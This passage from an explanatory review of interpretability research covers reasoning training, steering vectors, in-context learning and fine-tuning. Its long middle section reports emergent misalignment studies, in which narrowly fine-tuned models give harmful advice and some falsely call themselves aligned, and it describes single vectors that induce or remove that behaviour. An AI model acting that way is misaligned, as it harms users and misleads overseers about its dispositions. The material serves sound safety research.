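where R is its reward. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the former more likely and the latter less so. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from their correctness. GRPO can therefore only favour solutions that the model already finds some of the time, whereas supervised training pushes it to imitate text it might never have written.

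The comparison is confounded by the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for supervised training than in the main GRPO run. The contrast was also weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO activated many more heads after step 500, in a pattern closer to that of supervised training. Park and colleagues suspect that a model that is weaker at mathematics has to change more.

### Steering base models to reason

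Another way to find out what reasoning training adds is to freeze the original weights and train only a small addition. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added to the residual stream. A vector at the last layer closed over half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full fine-tuning. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. So the token-level explanation that Ward and colleagues ruled out for backtracking accounts for much of the improvement here, where the model already had the ability and needed a different first word to use it.

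Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reconstruct whole reasoning models in this way. They first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, according to its activations. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. They then built a hybrid. The base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations pick a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. The researchers measured

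recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

in accuracy. These are five of their nine pairs on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
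| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Supervised, then reinforcement | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |

Recovery averaged about 76% across three benchmarks for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, though their published results for the three benchmarks average 8.5%. The 32-billion-parameter models give the fairest comparison because they share a base model and reach similar scores. Steering gained 20.7 points in the ORZ pair and 5.4 in the distilled pair. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also changes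 the behaviours themselves.

Although the hybrid consults the reasoning model at every token, it doesn't seem to be simply copying it. The researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in the ORZ pairs, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model worse. In the two ORZ pairs they tested, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The hybrid shows that a base model can carry out the steps when something else decides which one comes next, but not that it could make those decisions itself.

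Ward and colleagues found their backtracking direction in the Llama pair in the table, and Constantin Venhoff and Neel Nanda worked on both papers. Steering closed essentially none of the gap between this pair's base and distilled models on any of the three benchmarks. The base model therefore contains a signal that can trigger backtracking in the distilled model, but steering the base model doesn't make it reason like the distilled one. Distillation may have built or heavily reworked the mechanism that responds to this signal, in which case backtracking in the distilled model depends partly on new circuitry. Venhoff and colleagues also note that their training method may have failed to find steering vectors that would have worked.

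## Emergent misalignment and the selection of personas

Steering never made Llama's base model backtrack, but research on emergent misalignment has found that adding a single vector to an ordinary chat model can be enough to make it recommend crimes. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Many researchers explain it as a change of persona, meaning a character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. On this account, fine-tuning selects a malicious character that the model already has instead of building a new one.

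### Insecure code and its controls

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They took safety-trained chat models and fine-tuned them on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general prompts, according to the summary of the experiment in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training answers were secure code, or when the insecure code was presented as educational.

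Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with the same data on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
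| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

Average scores don't show how often a model misbehaves. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. By this measure, 17% to 35% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice.

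A rival explanation is that narrow fine-tuning merely wears away safety training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this version about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version, so the effect doesn't depend on removing safety training.

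They also produced emergent misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less detail than a written answer, they suggest that the training may tap into a representation the model already has.

### Selection as a Bayesian update

The selection account treats each training example as evidence about who is answering. A character that would probably have given the answer gains weight, and one that probably wouldn't have loses it:

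new weight of a character ∝ old weight × P(answer | request, character)

Suppose a model gives weight to three possible characters, and every training answer contains a vulnerability that nobody asked for. The numbers here are made up:

| Character | Starting weight | Chance of writing the vulnerable code | Weight after 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 98% | 0.02 | 72% | 11% | 1% |
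| Careless programmer | 1.5% | 0.3 | 17% | 38% | 27% |
| Malicious programmer | 0.5% | 0.6 | 11% | 51% | 72% |

For the first example, the three products are 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, 0.015 × 0.3 = 0.0045 and 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.003. Dividing each by their sum gives the new weights. The malicious programmer also has views on subjects other than code, so the model's answers on those subjects get worse too.

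The result of the educational control follows from the same formula. If the user asks for vulnerable code to teach a class, all three characters would supply it with about the same probability, so that factor cancels and the weights on the characters barely change.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, named this account and stated it most fully in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they say the idea isn't original to them. On this account, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the "Assistant" that answers users. Later training updates this distribution without reducing it to a single persona, and the conversation can shift it further. To predict what the system will do, one should therefore ask what the Assistant would do.

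The persona selection explanation has also been applied to another surprising result from Betley's group. A model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example saying that the United States has 38 states. The proposed reason is that someone who uses those names is more likely to be writing in that century.

The formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. In the example above, ten training answers would raise the probability of the malicious programmer above 99%, and 6,000 would leave almost no probability for any other persona. But real fine-tuned models still answer most questions acceptably. Marks and colleagues themselves call the strictest version, in which fine-tuning only conditions the model's predictions on new evidence, somewhat too strong for the data.

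### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for the selected character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. They trained it on the middle layer's activations for pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. Then they searched for the features that mattered:

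1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
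4. They subtracted these ten from the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour improved.

All ten worked in both directions. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, activates in pretraining text mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others activate on sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The toxic persona's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, although the researchers had chosen the candidates partly because their activation rose in misaligned models.

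Steering works in the original GPT-4o, so its later layers must already have been able to turn this signal into malicious answers. This is better evidence for amplification than the backtracking experiment. However, the original GPT-4o was itself a fine-tuned chat model, so its response to the feature may not come entirely from pretraining.

The method also favours finding reuse, because an autoencoder trained before the bad fine-tuning has no entry for a feature that the fine-tuning creates. Vetter and colleagues point out that comparing models this way reveals only which existing features became stronger or weaker.

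When 5% of the fine-tuning answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible only when 25% of the answers were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues undid the effect in the GPT-4o version trained on insecure code by training it further on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training it on good health advice instead of secure code lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. This fits selection, because a few good answers in any field are evidence against a malicious character.

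But of the two repaired models, the one retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The original fine-tuning had therefore taught a habit of writing insecure code that could persist after the broad misalignment was gone.

### Fine-tuning as one added vector

Some researchers go further and describe the whole fine-tuning run as the addition of one steering vector. In a special case, this is close to exact. A LoRA correction of rank 1 changes a weight matrix W to W + baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

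Wx + (a · x)b

The change always lies along b, and the input affects only its strength. If the layer writes to the residual stream, fine-tuning has added a steering vector whose strength varies. Wang and colleagues report that a group led by Edward Turner tried corrections this small, applied to a single weight matrix, while looking for the simplest setting that produces emergent misalignment.

Larger fine-tuning runs may converge on a similar vector. Anna Soligo and colleagues took several models, each fine-tuned on different data, and computed the average difference between each model's activations for misaligned and aligned answers. The resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Removing one of these directions at every layer cut a model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone cut the rate to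 4%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews these results.

Removing the same direction only from the LoRA correction's output left the misalignment rate at 13%. Most of the misalignment signal must therefore arise when the rest of the network processes that output. The single vector describes a direction that the effects of fine-tuning converge on, not the change to the weights. The agreement between models is also less surprising because all of them were low-rank fine-tunes of the same starting model.

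Vetter and colleagues tested single feature vectors from existing autoencoders in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best feature reached 16%, compared with 25% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features averaged at most 0.2%.

A vector that can produce the behaviour need not be the one that fine-tuning uses. The features that had risen most during fine-tuning were no better at causing misalignment than the others. Subtracting the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 also did not consistently repair the fine-tuned models. Similarly, the direction that made a base model follow cues may not be the one that fine-tuning uses.

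Different kinds of bad advice can also select different characters. In GPT-4o, fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice more strongly activated features for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice more strongly activated one for understatement. Adding the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors. Wang and colleagues found that no single feature produced the same pattern of behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

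### Ethical personas that generalise

If fine-tuning selects characters, it should also be able to spread good behaviour. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Mistral-7B trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They wrote four constitutions, or lists of principles, and had another model revise unsafe answers to fit each one. Three were based on the ethical theories of consequentialism (judging acts by their outcomes), deontology (judging acts by rules and duties) and virtue ethics. The fourth described an agent subordinate to humans.

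The researchers then fine-tuned on 500 helpful answers and 500 revised safety answers from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. The models became safer in every category, including those the researchers had filtered out of the training data. The smallest reduction in unsafe answers was about 56 percentage points.

A generic "good assistant" could explain that, so Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of different moral outlooks. As the account predicts, models trained on consequentialist answers to harassment or crime agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and the deontological models did the reverse. The subordinate character generalised less well, and the virtue-ethics result is weak evidence because the starting model already agreed with virtue-ethics statements.

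The revised answers may have contained each theory's reasoning, in which case the models could have learned some of it directly. The researchers suspect that characters generalise poorly when the pretrained model represents them weakly, but they didn't measure how strongly it represented any of the four before fine-tuning.

### Models that call themselves aligned

One might expect a malicious character to describe itself consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked the models whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted them better. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and recorded how often at least one of the ten answers to a question was harmful.

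| Fine-tuning data | Questions with at least one harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models in the last three rows also usually rejected their worst answers. When the insecure-code model was shown its own answer next to an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless but 14% of the time if that answer was very harmful.

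The selection account does not predict which kinds of training data will produce a model that lies about its misalignment. Its defenders can reply that a malicious character would lie about itself, but the financial and medical models admitted their misalignment. Weckauff and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning can strengthen harmful behaviour without much strengthening the traits that govern self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were nearly perpendicular in every model.

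### Human-written villains

If emergent misalignment comes from a villainous persona learned in pretraining, fine-tuning on the documents that most resemble that persona should elicit it. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the misalignment features. The top documents included stories of manipulative characters, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion pieces. They took the best matches for three features, generated a user prompt for each document, and had a model clean up the text without changing its content or tone.

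Fine-tuning on these human-written texts produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on prompts and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents produced 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3 27B, with under 10% incoherent. Synthetic pairs based on random documents produced only 4.0% misaligned answers at the same learning rate, so the content of the documents also mattered.

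The account is consistent with this, because a story about a villain is not evidence that the assistant is a villain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, with synthetic answers indicating which persona to attach. Fine-tuning would then be recombining existing mechanisms rather than only amplifying them.

The difference depends on the learning rate, however. At the lowest rate, 1,000 synthetic pairs produced only 2.1% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, and 1,000 human-written texts produced 2.5%. The gap appeared at higher rates, where the human-written texts also made the models much less coherent, and incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. The human-written texts may therefore have produced less misalignment partly because web text disrupts a chat model.

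### Damage to the whole cast

If fine-tuning only selects a persona, it changes which character the Assistant plays and leaves the others intact, so a misaligned model should still be able to play a nurse or a farmer when asked. Costa and Vicente tested this by having models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, rating every item from 0 to 5 ten times.

After insecure-code training, the answers became cruder. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, up from 19% before fine-tuning, while secure code raised the share to 48%. A measure of the answers' consistency also fell, by an average of 75% across the four models after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning causes most of that loss.

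The fine-tuned models could still follow instructions. GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 attempts to look up numbers in a table using the same response format, and no model lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

In Qwen3-235B, the researchers also looked at the activations for 1,000 character descriptions. They measured how many directions the differences between characters occupied, using

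PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, PR is 10, and if one direction has nearly all of it, PR is close to 1. The insecure-code model had a lower value than the original and the secure-code model, most clearly in the last layers. Costa and Vicente conclude that fine-tuning can degrade the machinery for representing characters as well as reweight them. The result rests on one training run per condition, and a smaller spread doesn't show that the model has lost any particular character.

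### What selection leaves open

The choice of character depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. In the discussion below a repost of *The Persona Selection Model*, a critic argued that most people who write insecure code are badly trained, not malicious. The critic added that if the fine-tuned models had stayed well-behaved, supporters could have claimed that result as evidence too. In the made-up example above, if the careless programmer wrote the vulnerable code as often as the malicious one, the careless programmer would stay three times as likely however many examples followed, and the malicious programmer's probability would never exceed 25%.

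One of the authors replied that the training answers don't look like ordinary carelessness, since they add vulnerabilities to a few lines of code for no visible reason. The author estimated that about a sixth of the answers give every user full access to a file without being asked to, and added that the account needs only a rise in malicious behaviour over the starting model. This answers the objection about direction but leaves open how large the rise will be and which trait will dominate.

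Persona selection also explains dispositions better than abilities. Marks and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can teach new skills, such as the syntax an assistant needs to call a tool. They cite work in which small pretrained models seemed to acquire abilities from scratch when fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles. They warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the published evidence toward reuse.

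Finally, some effects of training appear where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model favours and a harmful one. When continuing the message, the model gave 88% probability to the side that led to the favoured task and 1% to the other. The pattern held across 50 versions of the test, while the pretrained model stayed near 50% on most of them. Fine-tuning had changed how the model predicted the coin flip, which is not a trait of any character in the conversation.

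## How far prompting and fine-tuning share mechanisms

A prompt can change which character a model plays or which task it performs. For example, after "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", a capable base model will probably continue with "light". This in-context learning changes no weights, so the pretrained weights must already be able to compute whatever the examples bring out. If fine-tuning on antonyms produced the same internal change as the prompt, that would be good evidence that the fine-tuned model permanently uses a mechanism it already had.

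The weights may contain the task itself or only a general way of learning tasks from examples. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one. When the training data contained few chains, the network learned to recognise the chain and recall its probabilities, but when there were many, it learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence. The two strategies used different subcircuits.

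Large models seem to use the examples in a prompt both to recognise a task and to work out the right answer. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) identified separate attention heads for these two processes in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. Only recognition implies that the particular task was in the model before fine-tuning.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues gave the best-known account of what examples change inside a model in a 2023 paper, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A function vector is a direction in activation space that makes a model perform a task without examples. For antonyms, the method works like this:

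1. Run the model on many prompts that list antonym pairs and end with an unfinished one.
2. Use patching to find the few attention heads that carry the task, and average each head's output at the last token over the prompts.
3. Add these averages together to get the vector v.
4. Give the model a prompt with no examples, such as "big →", and add αv to the residual stream at the last token, where α sets the strength.

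If the method works, the model answers "small". The vector comes from prompts about other words, so it must represent the task rather than the answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that the vector for a prompt with several examples is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for each example alone, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The attention heads also attended more to unambiguous examples. For instance, they attended less to a pair that fits both "capitalise the word" and "copy the word" than to one that fits only the first.

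Function vectors resemble the single vectors that researchers have used to reproduce emergent misalignment, which makes a shared mechanism plausible. But one vector isn't enough for some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an injected vector acts like a single example. In a simplified transformer, one example with input x and output y gives the map yxᵀ, whose output is always a multiple of y. They therefore predicted that a single vector would fail on certain one-to-one mappings, and confirmed this in real language models. Fine-tuning that teaches such a mapping must do more than add one vector of this kind.

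### More examples strengthen the same circuit

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) followed one circuit as the number of examples in the prompt grew. Each example was a pattern of three arbitrary words. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first (lamp, river, lamp), and under ABB it repeats the second (lamp, river, river). The model had to complete a new pattern with words that weren't in the examples.

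Earlier work found a three-stage circuit for this task in models that already did it well. Abstraction heads replace the words in each example with variables, so that "lamp, river, lamp" becomes A, B, A. Induction heads predict the next variable in the new pattern, and retrieval heads turn that variable back into a word.

With one example, Gemma 2-2B completed 17% of ABA patterns and 57% of ABB patterns correctly. Wessel could already identify all three stages with that one example. Accuracy on ABA rose to 93% with four examples and 99% with ten. Over the same range, the causal effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold, while mostly the same heads stayed at the top of the ranking. The ranking was similarly stable in Llama 3.1-8B but less so in Qwen 3-4B, where only one of the top five induction heads kept its place throughout.

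To test whether the circuit worked before the model was accurate, Wessel saved head outputs from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one example or none. These are the accuracies (in %) on ABA:

| Model | Examples in the patched prompt | No patch | Retrieval heads only | All stages | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 0 | 1.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 1 | 16.5 | 67.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
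| Llama 3.1-8B | 0 | 2.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1 | 59.5 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 1 | 27.0 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |

(With no examples, "all stages" means the induction and retrieval heads, because the abstraction heads write to the examples.)

Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicates which rule to follow, so the low scores there aren't failures. The model answered the same prompt with the first word when the patch came from ABA examples and with the second when it came from ABB examples.

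Part of this effect may come from the patch transferring the answer itself, since the two prompts ended with the same unfinished pattern and retrieval heads write the predicted word. Wessel replies that transferring only the answer would have produced the model's usual 99% accuracy, but a patch that covers only some of the heads could also transfer an answer incompletely. Patching the induction heads from prompts with entirely different words is a cleaner test, because those heads can then supply only the rule. In Llama, this raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 2.5% to 38.5%, about the same as with matching words (35.5%). In Gemma, accuracy reached 23%, compared with 31% with matching words.

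Wessel also built a function vector for each rule from Gemma's prompts with ten examples. Injecting it into prompts without examples raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 1% to 86%. With the retrieval heads switched off, injecting it gave only 13% accuracy, so the vector depends on a later stage that was already in the model. However, the injected vector was 25 times as strong as the one the heads produced, and at its natural strength, accuracy was 2%.

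These results are good evidence that examples amplify a circuit that pretraining built. But Wessel didn't fine-tune any of the models, and fine-tuning on the same patterns might not use the whole circuit. If every training pattern follows ABA, the model can learn to copy the first word without inferring a rule. It could therefore use the existing retrieval heads and bypass the first two stages.

### Gradient descent in the forward pass

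Another line of research claims that in-context learning is itself a kind of training. The simplest case is a linear model that predicts y = wx. Given examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), one step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from w₀ with learning rate η, changes the prediction for a new input x to

w₀x − η Σ (w₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

In one step of gradient descent on a linear model, each example's error changes the prediction for a new input, weighted by how well the example's input matches the new one. An attention head also computes a sum of values weighted by matches. Suppose the initial weight w₀ is 0, the learning rate η is 0.2, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, which predicts 6 for x = 3. An attention head can return the same prediction without computing w. It multiplies 3 by each example's input to get 3 and 6, uses these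 to weight the outputs 2 and 4, and returns 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on examples in its prompt, and several other groups derived similar results. The exact version requires linear attention, which omits the softmax that normalises attention weights in ordinary transformers. It also requires particular model weights and prompts that consist of regression examples. It does not prove that a language model trained on text carries out gradient descent.

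Two papers in 2024 pressed this objection. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argued that the constructed weights don't resemble those of real language models, and that the supporting experiments used models trained specifically to learn from examples. They also found that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples. The formula above adds up the examples, so their order makes no difference, but Wang, Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads tend to attend more to the latest examples. Deutch and colleagues criticised the measures of similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent, because untrained models, which can't learn from examples, scored about as well on them as trained ones.

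Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped the restrictions on attention and proved a different result. Let a be the output of an attention layer for the last token without the examples, and a′ its output with them. The next MLP block multiplies this output by a weight matrix W. They looked for a change M to the weights that would have the same effect as the examples:

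(W + M)a = Wa′

The smallest such change is

M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying M by a cancels ‖a‖² and leaves W(a′ − a), the difference the examples made. This requires only that a isn't zero. In a more general version that includes the residual stream, the change is a matrix of this type plus a vector similar to a steering vector.

The change is different for each query. For example, let W be the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 2). Then M adds 2 to the second output whenever the first input is 1. For another query with a = (0, 1), the same M does nothing, even if the examples would have changed that output too. Fine-tuning makes one change that has to work for every query. Dherin and colleagues approximated the separate changes with a single one fitted to up to 100 queries, but they tested this on a one-layer model of linear regression.

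The theorem holds for any weights, including random ones, so it can't explain why some models learn from examples and others don't. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the link to gradient descent is algebraic in this general form, since any series of weight changes can be rewritten as gradient descent on a suitable loss. Their evidence that the changes resemble real training comes from fine-tuning a small transformer on the same regression examples it received in the prompt. The two kinds of weight change reduced the error similarly and pointed in similar directions. Whether this holds for language is an open question.

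### The same data in the prompt and in training

If prompting and fine-tuning caused the same change, a model should generalise in the same way from both. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset of invented facts or put the dataset in its prompt, where they sometimes included only a sample of one in eight documents if the dataset was large.

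The clearest difference came from descriptions of fictional celebrities. The training text gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when the data was in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, scoring below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names offered. It preferred names it had been trained to predict, whatever the question. Fine-tuning had therefore taught it which names to produce without enabling it to get from a description to the right name.

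The gap was smaller on other data. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects. Neither method did well on categories about which the data contained only one fact.

Lampinen and colleagues then asked a language model to draw inferences, including reversals, from the data in its prompt, and added these to the fine-tuning set. This closed most of the gap, and in many cases the fine-tuned model outperformed the one with the data in its prompt. So the pretrained model could already make these inferences, but ordinary fine-tuning on the facts didn't lead it to use that ability. They tested only one model and didn't examine its internals.

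Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern with artificial grammars. They gave 18 base models strings from a grammar, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested whether the models could tell new valid strings from strings with one error. Fine-tuning worked better on the original grammar in most models. On grammars with some rules changed, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the grammar was very close to the original. This is compatible with the celebrity result, because recognising strings from a similar grammar doesn't require reversing a fact.

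Ghosh and colleagues also compared how hard individual strings were under each method. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew, so the two methods became less alike as the models learned more. Even the similarity with few examples is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because both methods start from the same base model, for which some strings are already harder than others.

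### Evidence from shared heads

The study of cue-following provides stronger evidence of overlap. Patching heads from the same circuit reduced caving both after light fine-tuning and in the base model when its prompt included a few ordinary dialogue turns.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied a task with invented labels, in which "foo" might follow pleasant sentences and "bar" unpleasant ones. About 20 middle-layer heads write the class of each sentence into the label after it. About 90 upper-layer heads match the class of a new sentence against these records and copy the corresponding label. The base model's heads still did this retrieval after instruction tuning, so the circuit for learning from examples survived, but this doesn't show that instruction tuning worked through that circuit.

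*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning a model on one task made it worse at learning from examples in the prompt. This would be expected if fine-tuning and in-context learning depend on some of the same attention weights. But interference is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than reuse is, because changing a shared weight can harm one function while building another.

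### Harmful examples in the prompt

Afonin and colleagues reported that emergent misalignment can occur without fine-tuning, when narrow harmful examples in a prompt make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), misalignment rose when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. The size of the effect varied with the model and the content.

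This resembles the result that insecure code causes little misalignment when the user requests it for teaching. In both cases, the harmful text has a broad effect only when it is evidence about how the assistant behaves. The similarity supports the idea that prompting and fine-tuning both select a persona, but it is only a similarity in behaviour. A direct test would check whether the examples in the prompt activate the same persona features as fine-tuning, and whether subtracting those features removes the misalignment in both cases.

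The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore strongest for cue-following, where researchers intervened on the same circuit under both prompting and fine-tuning. For function vectors and the ABA circuit, they have shown in detail what examples in the prompt do, but not that fine-tuning does the same. Prompting and fine-tuning are not equivalent in general, since in the celebrity experiment the same facts led to opposite answers depending on whether the model read them in its prompt or was trained on them.

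## New facts and new rules learned by fine-tuning

Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning can store new information in the model's weights. For example, the shop might train its assistant on the return code of every product it sells. The shop invented these codes, so the model can't have learned them in pretraining.

Learning new information doesn't always require new mechanisms. The link between a kettle and code R7 is new *stored content*, and the assistant may store and recall it in the same way as facts from pretraining. If a customer asks whether a manager must approve the kettle's return, the assistant has to pass the code to the components that look up the approval rule, which may require a new *connection*. If the assistant must work out the last digit of each code from the others, it may need a new *algorithm*. The evidence differs greatly across these three cases.

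### How circuits for invented facts form

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued training four small language models on 10 million tokens of invented biographies of 50,000 people. The biographies were plain text, such as "Liora Shane Driscoll is a worker at Google," instead of questions and answers. They call this continual pretraining, although the dataset is narrow. Most of the people had invented names, and the others were real celebrities with invented details.

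The models learned facts about celebrities faster than facts about invented people. Ou and colleagues conclude that models absorb new knowledge more easily when it relates to what they already know. The difference may also arise partly because the base model can already tell celebrities apart, while the invented names are easy to confuse because the researchers assembled them at random from shared lists of first, middle and last names.

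At checkpoints throughout training, they searched for the circuit that completes sentences such as "Liora Shane Driscoll works for the company of". They used EAP-IG, as in the arithmetic study, and measured how concentrated the edge scores S were:

P(e) = S(e) / Σ S

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

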